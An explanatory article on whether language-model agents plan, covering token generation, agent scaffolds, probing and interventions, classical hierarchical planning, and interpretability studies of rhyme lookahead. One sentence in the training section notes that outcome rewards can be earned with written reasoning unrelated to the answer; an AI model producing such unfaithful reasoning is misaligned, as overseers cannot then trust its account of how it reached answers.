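# Hierarchical planning in language-model agents: whether reasoning over token sequences amounts to multi-step planning

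## How a language model produces text, reasons and acts

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to each small piece of text that could come next. Software companies use these models to build agents, which search files, run commands and write programs over dozens of steps with little help from a person. Work of that length seems to need a plan, often a hierarchical one, in which a few coarse steps come first and the details later. But the model produces its output one small piece at a time. Researchers disagree about whether such a system plans at all and, if it does, which part does the planning.

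### Tokens, layers and the loop

A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed list, the model's vocabulary. In English, most tokens are roughly words, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*.

A program first looks up the vector, or list of numbers, that stands for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, which produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One such run from input to output is called a forward pass. For example, a small research model in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) has 16 layers, vectors of 2,048 numbers, 1.48 billion adjustable parameters and a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens.

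Each position in the text keeps its own vector on the way up, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describe one layer as two additions:

h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the vector that enters the layer and h″ is the vector that leaves it. Attn (attention) brings in information from other positions, and in models that generate text it uses only earlier ones. MLP is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. The research model has sixteen layers, so it always repeats these steps sixteen times before producing a token, however hard the choice. Through attention, higher layers at all later positions can also use what a layer has computed at one position.

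Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the process with the words "So long and thanks for" and made-up but plausible probabilities. The first forward pass gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program that runs the model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. A temperature setting controls how often it draws a token other than the most probable one. Suppose it draws "all". The program appends the word and runs the network again on "So long and thanks for all". Now "the" has a probability of 0.77, "your" 0.17, "our" 0.04 and "of" 0.02. The program draws "the", appends it and starts a third pass, which would very probably yield "fish", since that completes the title of a novel by Douglas Adams. The loop ends when the model produces a special end-of-response token.

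Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a longer sequence, so "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. In this sense the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, including whole paragraphs, but the ordinary loop never lists or compares them. The loop also only appends tokens, so if "all" was a poor choice, later tokens can make up for it but can't remove it.

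### What training makes more likely

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program feeds the model an enormous amount of existing text, most of it from the web. At each position, the program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. The trained model gives high probability to whatever an author would plausibly have written next, which is not always what a user wants. Jurafsky and Martin recount that when someone asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it continued with a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, a good prediction of the next line in a list of exercises.

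Developers correct this with further training on instructions paired with suitable responses, and on pairs of responses where people preferred one to the other. They then add reinforcement learning on outcomes. The model writes attempts at a problem, a checker evaluates the results, and the training program makes the successful attempts more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists answer checkers, compilers, unit tests and proof checkers among the possible ways to evaluate results. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that, for the open Olmo 3 models, one set of computers generated attempts while another used them to update the model. The developers removed problems that the model already solved too often, because it could learn too little from them.

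Reinforcement learning on outcomes therefore favours any sequence of tokens that ends in a passed check, whether or not a person would have written it. The reward comes at the end and applies to the whole attempt, so an early token can become more probable because of what it led to hundreds of tokens later. In pretraining, the target at each position is the token that came next in the text. This difference is one reason to expect more planning from models trained with reinforcement learning, though it doesn't show that they plan. Because the reward depends only on the result, a model can also earn it with written reasoning that had little to do with its answer, a point *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes in its title.

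### Written reasoning

The reasoning a model writes before its answer or action is called the chain of thought, and a single instance of it is a reasoning trace. In 2022 researchers elicited such text by putting worked solutions into the prompt for the model to imitate; developers now train models to produce it by default. In a typical school problem, Herman feeds the birds half a cup of seed every morning and half a cup every afternoon from December through February, and the task is to find how much seed he needs. The worked solution adds 31, 31 and 28 to get 90 days, adds the two halves to get one cup a day, and multiplies to get 90 cups. Once "90 days" is in the text, every later forward pass has it as input and does not have to compute it again.

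The same loop generates both the chain of thought and the answer. In the format that OpenAI (2025) documented for its gpt-oss models, special tokens label the chain of thought as "analysis" and the answer to the user as "final". Both are sequences of tokens, distinguished only by these labels and the training that goes with them.

### How an agent fixes a bug

A model alone can only produce text. To let it act, developers add a program called a scaffold (or harness), which calls the model repeatedly, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. Suppose a web shop shows ten products per page but lists eleven pages when it has exactly 100 products. A user reports this bug to an agent, and a short run might go as follows.

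| Step | Text the model writes | What the scaffold does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasoning: the count is one too high when the last page is full; find where the code computes it. Command: `grep -rn "page_count" shop/` | Runs the search and returns the line `page_count = items // per_page + 1` |
| 2 | Reasoning: whole-number division plus one is wrong when nothing is left over; round up instead. Command: an edit that puts in `(items + per_page - 1) // per_page` | Changes the file and returns a confirmation |
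| 3 | Reasoning: make sure nothing else broke. Command: `pytest` | Runs the tests and returns `14 passed` |
| 4 | A message that the page count is now correct, with no command | Finds no command, ends the run and shows the message |

The token loop produces the middle column, and ordinary software produces the right-hand column. In OpenAI's format, the model ends a command with a special token. The scaffold stops sampling there, runs the command, inserts the output into the text as a new message and starts the model again. The scaffold of *HAFixAgent* (2025), a bug-repair agent, runs each command in a sealed-off environment and stops when the agent reaches a limit on steps, cost or time. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that OpenAI's coding agent Codex continues until the model writes a message without a command.

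Real runs are longer than four steps. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) reports an average of 36.6 steps over 8,649 runs of three models in mini-swe-agent, a scaffold that offers only shell commands. Developers can apply reinforcement learning to a whole run. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a test suite checks only the final state of the code, so a good search command at the start is rewarded only if the repair many steps later passes the tests.

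The model's parameters stay the same throughout the run, and only the text carries over from one step to the next. Codex sends the model the entire history at every call, and this history grows with each step. Bolin writes that Codex replaces the history with a condensed version when it exceeds a limit. OpenAI advises developers to pass the chain of thought back to the model between commands but to drop it after the final answer. A plan written only in the chain of thought may therefore guide a whole repair but be missing when the user asks for the next one.

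### Looking inside the network

Researchers can read the text and commands that an agent produces. They can also record every vector in a forward pass, but these are harder to interpret because each is a list of thousands of unlabeled numbers. They usually start with a probe, a small model trained to extract one piece of information from the network's internal activity. The simplest probes compute little more than a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector.

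A good model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and not "is", although the nearest noun is singular. To find out whether the network represents whether the subject is singular or plural, researchers record its vectors for many sentences, train a probe on some of them to tell the two apart, and test it on the rest. If the probe is reliably right, the vectors contain the information. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this the information condition. They add a use condition, which requires that the information also guide what the network does next.

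A probe can succeed even when the use condition does not hold. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. The probe may detect something that only correlates with the property, or it may be flexible enough to compute the property itself. To control for this last possibility, researchers train the same probe on random labels and count only its advantage over that baseline. But no baseline can show that the model uses the property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained models on data in which a linguistic property could not help with the task, and probes recovered the property about as well as they did from models with ordinary training. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed different sets of features from a model's activity. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the model's output far more than removing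 an equal number that mattered only to the probe. A model's behaviour can also fail to reveal information that a probe finds. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a probe indicated that the models internally distinguished "A causes B" from "B causes A", but their yes-or-no answers from the same forward pass did not express the difference.

Claims about planning are especially open to this mistake. Suppose a probe at the word "keys" predicts that the verb, four words later, will be "are". The plural of "keys" is enough to explain this without foresight. Similarly, if a probe finds traces of "fish" when the text has only reached "So long and thanks", the network may have recognised the title, which helps it to predict the next word. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that readable information about later text may reflect anticipation or may just be useful for the current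 prediction.

To settle the matter researchers change the information and watch the output. This is a causal intervention. If w is the direction in which a probe reads singular or plural, they can erase that information from a vector h by subtracting the part that lies along w:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

They can also swap in the corresponding part from a run on another sentence, or push the vector towards "plural" and see whether "are" becomes more probable. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which erasing information about grammatical number damaged the model's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. Researchers can also intervene on written text. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* cuts reasoning traces short at different points and measures how far the model's predicted answer shifts.

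Interventions also have weaknesses. If erasing some information does not change the output, the network may hold the same information elsewhere, and if the output does change, the researchers may have disturbed more than they meant to. Barez and colleagues point out that most current methods for tracing a computation through the network explain the choice of a single token. Behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to trace, which particularly limits the study of planning.

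### Where a plan could be

Roughly, planning means choosing steps by their expected results. The agent in the web shop searched, then edited, then tested, as a programmer with a plan would. The question is whether any part of the system chose those steps for their expected results, and if so, which part.

The plan to search, edit and test could have come from the network's internal activity, the written reasoning or the surrounding program. When the model wrote the search command, its internal vectors may already have represented the edit and the test, and these may have shaped the command. In written reasoning, a model can set out several steps, weigh them and leave the result in the text for every later forward pass to use. The surrounding program, or scaffold, can require a list of steps before any edit, or keep the run going until the tests pass; Codex gives the model a tool for recording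 and updating a task plan. Working agents often combine all three, and where the plan came from affects whether "next-token predictor" is still an adequate description of the model inside them. An orderly run does not show where the plan came from, because many programmers describe their work in the same order in the text that models learn from, and the model could be repeating that pattern.

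## What counts as planning, and what makes a plan hierarchical

Distinguishing planning from repeating a familiar sequence requires a definition that does not depend on how sensible the result looks. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, developed one.

### The planning problem

A planning problem consists of the states the world can be in, the actions that turn one state into another, an initial state and a goal. STRIPS, a planning program from the early 1970s, set the usual pattern. A state is the set of facts that are true in it. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it adds and removes. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, define the result of an action a in a state s in essentially this way:

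s′ = (s − removed(a)) ∪ added(a), if the preconditions of a hold in s

An action is possible only if its preconditions hold. A plan solves the problem if every action in it is possible when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. Researchers often write planning problems in a formal language, PDDL, so that a program can check the plans.

Cohen (1982), in *Planning and Problem Solving*, works through the problem of getting a cup of coffee. At the start you are in the kitchen with a grinder, money and boiling water, but no beans. The STRIPS program works backwards from the goal. It finds an action that would supply what is missing, then treats that action's unmet preconditions as new problems. Making coffee requires beans, and buying beans requires being at the store. Going to the store has the side effect of making "in the kitchen" false, so the program adds a trip home. The finished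 plan is to go to the store, buy beans, go to the kitchen, make coffee and pour it.

Cohen defines planning as deciding on a course of action before acting, and a plan as a representation of a course of action. Someone who reads five steps for making coffee on a card has a plan without having planned. Anyone who carries out those steps is following a plan, whoever made it. Someone who walks into the kitchen every morning and does whatever the sight of the kettle prompts may make coffee without a plan.

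Reinforcement learning has an exact counterpart to this habit: the policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, use "planning" for something else, namely using a model of the environment to compute how good each state is and so improve a policy. The value V of a state, if the agent acts as well as possible from there on, is

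V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, the sum runs over all s′, and γ is a number, usually below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The formula uses p to predict consequences and the maximum to compare alternatives. Once the policy is finished, an agent can follow it without predicting or comparing, so the same action can come from planning at one time and habit at another.

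### Five criteria

These distinctions give four criteria for planning and one for hierarchy. The last column shows what would count as failing each criterion in the coffee problem.

| Criterion | What it requires | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The system represents a goal, and changing the goal changes the steps | You ask for tea, and it still buys coffee beans |
| Prediction | It works out what a step would lead to before taking it | It plans to make coffee while standing in the store |
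| Comparison | It weighs alternatives before committing itself to one | It never considers buying a cup instead of making one |
| Control | The plan causes the later steps | You change "beans" to "ground coffee" in the plan, and it buys beans anyway |
| Coarse to fine | It fixes coarse steps before their details, and the details can change while the coarse step stands | One store is shut, and it gives up on buying beans instead of trying another |

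No single criterion is enough for planning. Turning a thermostat's dial changes how the heating behaves, but the thermostat predicts nothing, and a weather forecaster predicts without choosing any action. Comparison need not cover every possibility. STRIPS, for example, considers only actions that would supply a condition that is still missing. Comparison is the hardest criterion to check from outside, because a system's behavior may not show that it considered and rejected an alternative.

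The control criterion applies Millière and Buckner's use condition to plans, so a probe alone cannot show that a plan meets it. Researchers have to change the plan and see whether the later steps change with it. The causal definition of latent planning, which is planning that a network does not write down, is based on the same idea.

### Recipes, tables, intuition and other people's plans

A person can recite a memorised recipe without doing any planning. The recipe is a plan, and its author may have taken years to develop it, but the person reciting it doesn't predict results or weigh alternatives, and can't give a recipe they haven't memorised. If they mistakenly say "take five eggs" instead of "take four eggs", they may continue without adjusting the flour. A model may also be reciting, so a well-formed plan from it is weak evidence of planning.

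The philosopher Ned Block imagines a harder case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Programmers list every sensible conversation that two parties could type in an hour. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine replies sensibly to anything, yet Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

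The same construction works for chess. A table that lists a perfect move for every position would never lose a game it could have drawn or won, yet it would fail all five criteria. The table doesn't predict or compare anything, and each lookup is independent, so no plan carries over from one move to the next. Changing the goal, for example to losing on purpose, would require a different table. Whoever filled in the table had to work out where the moves led, but they did so before the game began.

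The obvious objection to Block's machine is that its table would be too large to build. Block considers a rough estimate of 10^1500 strings for an hour's conversation, more than the number of particles in the universe, and answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, since his target is a claim about what intelligence means. That answer doesn't apply to language models, because the question there is what real systems do. A network with 1.48 billion parameters, like the small research model described earlier, cannot hold such a table, but it could mislead people without storing the whole thing. Block also suggests a hybrid with fewer stored conversations and a bag of tricks, which might do as well as most people would. A network might similarly get through many planning tasks using remembered fragments and rules of thumb, so researchers need problems for which memory is little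 help.

Others reject Block's conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its internal processes, bears on whether it is intelligent. If the same held for planning, good enough behavioural tests would show whether a system plans, with no need to examine its internal processes. Behavioural tests do rule out many systems, including the simple chess table, which fails as soon as the goal changes. But a larger table with a section for every goal would pass that test without predicting or comparing anything. For planning, then, Block's argument seems stronger.

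Block also imagines a computer that calculates the motion of every particle in a person's body and so reproduces everything the person would do. His view that this machine is not intelligent either is less convincing. By the criteria above, planning does take place in it, because the simulated person has goals, foresees results and weighs options, and all of this causes the output. This case is relevant to models that learn to predict what people will write next, since some of those people were planning. Such a model could reproduce the surface of their text or some of the process behind it, and Block's argument gives no reason to treat the two cases alike.

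A strong chess player with one second per move has little time to calculate. The player probably still meets the goal criterion, because they would choose differently if a draw were enough to win the tournament. Prediction and comparison happened mostly during years of study, which left the player with something like a finished policy. The player may also look a move or two ahead too quickly to notice, but the move alone doesn't show whether this happened. Researchers face the same difficulty when a network plays a good move after one forward pass.

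Someone else can also do the planning. In another of Block's examples, Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Both grandmasters face brilliant play, but Jones only relays their moves. A builder who works from an architect's drawings does some of the planning. The architect chose the design, and the drawings control the work, since moving a wall on paper moves it on the site. But the builder plans lower-level steps, such as having the wiring installed before the drywall covers it. Whether the builder plans therefore depends on which steps you ask about. The same is true of an agent when a user or a scaffold supplies the coarse steps and the model works out the rest.

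On a strict definition, planning requires a goal, prediction, comparison and control together. A lenient definition requires only a goal and control, meaning that a represented aim steers the later steps, however the system found them. The recited recipe and the chess table fail both definitions. HACKER, a program that Sussman built to improve with practice and described in *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*, can meet one and fail the other. It first tries a procedure from its library and writes a new one only if none applies. When a stored procedure fits, the goal selects it and it controls what follows, which satisfies the lenient definition but not the strict one, because HACKER weighed no alternative. The lenient definition has precedent, since Cohen counts recalling a stored outline and filling in its steps as one of four approaches to planning. People who accept the same experimental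 results can therefore disagree about whether a model plans because they define planning differently.

### Two meanings of "hierarchical"

Cohen points out that the word "hierarchical" has two senses in this field. In the broader sense, it means nested, as most plans are. A plan for the day contains lunch, and lunch contains finding a place and ordering. STRIPS also produces nested subgoals, because each action's preconditions become smaller problems, but it plans everything at one level of detail. A hierarchical planner in the narrower sense first makes a simplified version of the whole plan, then more detailed versions. An indented outline shows only nesting, since its author could have worked out the details first and grouped them under headings afterwards.

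Earl Sacerdoti's ABSTRIPS, an extension of STRIPS, was an early hierarchical planner in the narrower sense. It ranks preconditions by how critical they are and first plans for only the most critical, as if the others already held. Cohen calls each such simplified version of the problem an abstraction space. A person supplies a rough ranking, and the program adjusts it. It moves preconditions that no action can change to the top and raises those that no short plan can achieve. The rest keep their rank.

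In Cohen's example you now have no grinder, and no store sells one. The existence of the bank and the stores gets rank 5, having a grinder gets 4, having beans, money or boiling water gets 2, and being in the right place gets 1. At level 5 the program finds two plans, making coffee and buying a cup of coffee. It tries making coffee first, finds no way to get a grinder at level 4, and drops the plan before it has planned how to get beans or water. It then returns to buying a cup of coffee, adding the need for money at level 2 and the trips to the bank and the store at level 1. STRIPS would have planned the trips to the bank and the bean store before finding that it couldn't get a grinder.

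A hierarchical task network is built from tasks, not preconditions, together with constraints on those tasks, such as their order. Erol and colleagues give the example of a trip from Washington to Las Vegas, in which the traveler has to go there, see a show and get rich in either order, and then go home. For tasks too coarse to carry out directly, the planner has methods, each of which pairs a coarse task with a more detailed network that would accomplish it. For example, a method might pair "go from X to Y" with "rent a car, then drive from X to Y". The planner picks a coarse task, replaces it with the network from one of that task's methods, and repeats this until only executable tasks remain. Then it looks for an order that satisfies all the constraints.

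This changes what counts as a solution. In STRIPS, any sequence of actions that makes the goal true is a solution. A task network can require you to build a house, in which case buying one would not satisfy it. The person who writes the methods can also exclude unwanted routes. If the method for driving to New York requires a driver's licence, the planner won't send you to driving school to get one. Much of the knowledge of how to break up a task therefore comes from the person who wrote the methods.

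Sutton and colleagues' options framework describes an action that can last several steps, called an option, as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. I is the set of states in which the option can start, π is the policy that chooses actions while it runs, and β gives the probability that it ends in each state it reaches. For "open the door", I contains the states where there is a door, π reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and β ends the option when the door is open. A higher-level policy chooses among options as if they were single actions, and ordinary actions count as options that last one step. For example, a traveller can compare flying with driving without considering how to lift a telephone receiver to call a taxi. Choosing at several levels of detail is also central to the AI researcher Yann LeCun's account of hierarchical planning.

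Options fit the coarse-to-fine criterion well, since the policy π can adjust to a stiff knob while the option "open the door" stays the same. But an agent can have options without planning. It could choose and carry out each one by habit, and its behaviour would be hierarchical even though it predicted nothing. Sutton and colleagues also show that an agent can do better than planned by interrupting an option partway, so hierarchy can be useful even when the agent doesn't have to finish each coarse step.

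People don't always work from coarse to fine either. Cohen describes research by Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth which found that human plans often grow from concrete pieces, as opportunities arise. For example, someone plans to buy groceries on the way to a football game, then realises that the groceries will wilt during the game and has to replan. Requiring coarse-to-fine order at every point would exclude a good deal of human planning, so it is more reasonable to require that some coarse steps came first and guided the choice of details.

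### What decomposition saves, and when it fails

The main reason to plan hierarchically is the number of possibilities. Suppose a task takes 12 steps, with four choices at each. The number of possible sequences is

4^12 = 16,777,216

Now suppose you know three independent subgoals, each of which takes four steps. Each has 4^4 = 256 possible sequences, and you can search them separately:

3 × 4^4 = 768

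That is nearly 22,000 times fewer. In general, n steps with b choices each give b^n sequences, while splitting them into pieces of m steps gives (n/m) × b^m. If the pieces stay the same size, the total for the split task grows only in proportion to the task's length. At 36 steps, about the average length of the bug-repair runs mentioned earlier, 4^36 is about 4.7 × 10^21, while nine pieces of four steps give 2,304 sequences. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* shows that hierarchical planning can reduce an exponential search to a linear one, but under assumptions it describes as hard to guarantee in general.

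The arithmetic depends on the assumptions that the right subgoals are already known and that the steps chosen for one subgoal don't affect the others. Finding the subgoals may be the hard part. If the steps do affect each other, a planner may have to try every combination of sequences, which brings the total back to 256 × 256 × 256 = 16,777,216. The order of the subgoals can matter as well, and ten subgoals have 3,628,800 possible orders. Erol and colleagues proved that, for hierarchical planning with unrestricted task networks, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a plan exists.

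Early planning programs often treated subgoals as independent and repaired the plan if they were not. Sussman found a three-block problem, now known as the Sussman anomaly, that defeats this approach. Block C starts on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is to build a tower by achieving two subgoals, "A on B" and "B on C", moving only one block at a time.

If you start with "A on B", you put C on the table and A on B, but then you have to take A off to put B on C. If you start with "B on C", you can do it in one move, but A is then under both C and B, so you have to take B off C and C off A before you can move A. Whichever subgoal you complete first, you have to undo it to achieve the other. HACKER therefore ends up with a five-move plan: B onto C, B off again, C off A, B back onto C, and A onto B.

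Three moves are enough: C onto the table, B onto C, and A onto B. The first and last moves serve "A on B", and the middle one serves "B on C". A planner that finishes one subgoal before starting the other can't find this solution, because it requires interrupting work on "A on B" to achieve "B on C".

Later programs handled the conflict in different ways. Cohen describes how INTERPLAN moves the smaller subgoal of clearing A ahead of both main goals, and how a program by Richard Waldinger tries a new step at earlier points in the plan until it finds one where the step does no damage. Sacerdoti (1975), in *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, introduced a representation that leaves subgoals unordered so the planner doesn't commit to an order too early. These remedies all require the planner to consider how subgoals interact, which loses part of the saving from treating them separately. ABSTRIPS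 has a related weakness. *An analysis of ABSTRIPS* found that it assumes the preconditions it classes as details are independent, and that it can make planning worse when they are not.

When subgoals are independent, an agent can finish them one at a time, in any order, without looking ahead. Success on such a task is therefore little evidence of planning, however many steps it takes. Subgoals can also interfere, as when an agent repairs two bugs in the same function and the second repair undoes the first. A three-move problem with interfering subgoals can be a better test of planning, provided the agent has not already seen the answer.

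## Whether models settle on later words before writing earlier ones

Writing the second line of a rhyming couplet involves two subgoals that can interfere with each other. The line has to make sense, and its last word has to rhyme with the last word of the first line. A writer who attends only to the sense may reach the end and find that no rhyme fits. A language model could write a plausible line and pick the best available rhyme at the end, or it could choose the last word first and write towards it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated which of these happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

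### The rabbit at the line break

The researchers gave Haiku the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

To trace where "rabbit" came from, they trained a substitute for the MLP parts of Haiku's layers, with 30 million features. A feature is a component of the network's activity that stays at zero on most text and ideally responds to a single concept, so researchers can label it by reading the passages that activate it. They found that much of the computation behind "rabbit" took place at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" there, and the "rabbit" features later raised the probability of "rabbit" at the end of the line. They had expected Haiku to improvise, with features for sound and features for meaning adding up to "rabbit"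 only just before it wrote the word.

The substitute reproduces Haiku only approximately, so the researchers changed activity inside Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku tended to end the line with "habit". When they suppressed the features for both words and added a "green" feature from another poem, Haiku could end the line with "green", although that doesn't rhyme. The same change at other tokens had no effect.

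The planned word also affected the words before it. When the researchers traced the word "like", they found that the same "rabbit" features had activated features for comparisons, which are usually active before phrases such as "like a". Without the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote different words before the rhyme, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The researchers also added "rabbit" or "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended the line with the matching word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" added, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

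These results show that Haiku can settle on a word in advance, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from the cases where their method worked, and it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. In the rest, Haiku may not have planned a word, or the substitute model may have lacked features for it.

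### A definition with two conditions

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the two effects into a definition. A model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a word or concept t that meets two conditions:

1. It causes the model to produce t later than the next token, which they call forward planning.
2. It causes the model to produce earlier words that make t fit, which they call backward planning.

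Many earlier studies only checked whether a probe could read later words from a network's activity. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although counting in twos requires no planning. Their second condition also excludes some representations that do affect the later word. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may prevent it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation probably did not affect the words in between.

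Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test requires the model to look only one word ahead. The model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", where "an" is correct only because "accountant" begins with a vowel sound. In the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, a family of open models, they found features for "accountant" that were active before the model had written "an". Those features activated others that promote words beginning with "acc", which in turn activated features that promote "an".

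The test used 458 such descriptions, 105 of which required "an", and five Qwen-3 models. All five wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, but a model could do that by always guessing "a". The 0.6B and 1.7B models never wrote "an". The 4B and 8B models did better, but only the 14B model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. In a similar test about how many dogs were left, some of the smaller models wrote "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb, so lacking the answer does not fully explain their failures.

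Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the features mattered by setting them to zero where a model had succeeded and multiplying them by five where it had failed. Zeroing them made "an" less probable where it was correct, and boosting them made it much more probable, even in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because the models write "a" by default and need information about the later word only to write "an" instead. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

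When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the "accountant" features while holding all other features fixed, this hurt as often as it helped. The "accountant" features must therefore have promoted "an" mostly through other features, not just because their vectors happened to point in a similar direction. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that explanation is less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where they found the same kind of mechanism.

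Couplets gave weaker evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete couplets from 985 first lines, and the 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. It usually showed little sign of planning when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that signal an approaching line ending made it attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match.

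They then suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different one. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the first condition. To test the second, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the altered line, and let the model finish each while they kept boosting the new sound. If the model had written the altered line to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have found that rhyme more often from the altered line than from the original. It found the rhyme about equally often from both. A few couplets did contain features for a particular upcoming word, such as "night" before "in the night", but the model seemed to use these to prepare a short phrase rather than a whole line.

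Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning appears late because it is hard to learn. A model must learn a separate way for each kind of planned word to influence the words before it, and pretraining puts little pressure on it to do so. If the model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it anyway, and the model can still predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistakes, which may create more pressure to plan. Their experiments did not test this explanation.

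### How far method explains the disagreements

Other studies seem to contradict each other. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (*What's the Plan?*, 2026) report implicit planning in all 23 open models they tested, starting at 1B parameters. Ma and Rui (*Where's the Plan?*, 2026) could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the larger models of three families, but found that only Gemma-3-27B used this information. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, 2025) gave Haiku's carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B and found that it improvised. The experiments differ in what the researchers changed and what they counted as a plan.

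| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | What the plan specifies | Test of the words in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features at the line break | A particular word | Does the line take a different route? |
| Hanna and Ameisen (couplets) | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Sound features at the end of the first line | A rhyme sound | Does the altered line make the new rhyme easier to reach? |
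| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Average activity at the last word or the line break | A rhyme sound | Does the line lead to the rhyme without the first line? |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | The whole vector at the last word or the line break | A rhyme sound | None |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Features before the planned word | A particular word | Does at least one word in between change? |

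Maar and colleagues used a technique called steering. They averaged a model's vectors over 85 first lines with one rhyme sound, did the same for another sound, and added the difference to the vector h at a single token:

h̃ = h + 1.5 (m₂ − m₁)

Here m₁ is the average for the original sound and m₂ is the average for the new one. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering. When the researchers steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

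Steering at the last word of the first line, here "wing", worked in every model. But that result is weak evidence that the models chose the rhyme in advance. Steering at "wing" changes the sound that the model later uses to find a rhyme, much as editing the first line would, so a model that chose its rhyme at the last moment would also end the line with "light". The line break is a better place to test because it has no sound of its own, so any information about the rhyme there must come from earlier computation. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

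At that position their results agree with those of Ma and Rui, who did not test Gemma 2. Ma and Rui used activation patching, which replaces vectors in one run of a model with vectors from another. For example, they inserted vectors from a line ending in "fear" while the model was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "fright". In one successful case, the second line then ended with "someone would appear". They measured how often such replacements redirected the rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the vectors at the first line's last word worked in the early layers but largely stopped working around layer 30, where replacing those at the line break began to work. The effect at the line break peaked at 63% in that model but stayed near zero in the others, including the 70B version of Llama-3.

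Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, the units within a layer that fetch information from other positions. Replacing only what these five heads carried from the last word to the line break had 90% of the effect of replacing the entire vector at the line break. Their study used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But when they repeated the comparison with steering and many more prompts, the largest model of each family behaved the same way. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of token, and little from the choice between steering and patching.

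Probes at the line break outperformed probes at the next token by a margin that grew with model size, and the margin was also clear in the largest Qwen and Llama models. But replacing the activity at the line break did not change which rhyme those models produced. They appear to have copied information about the rhyme to the line break but not to have used that copy later.

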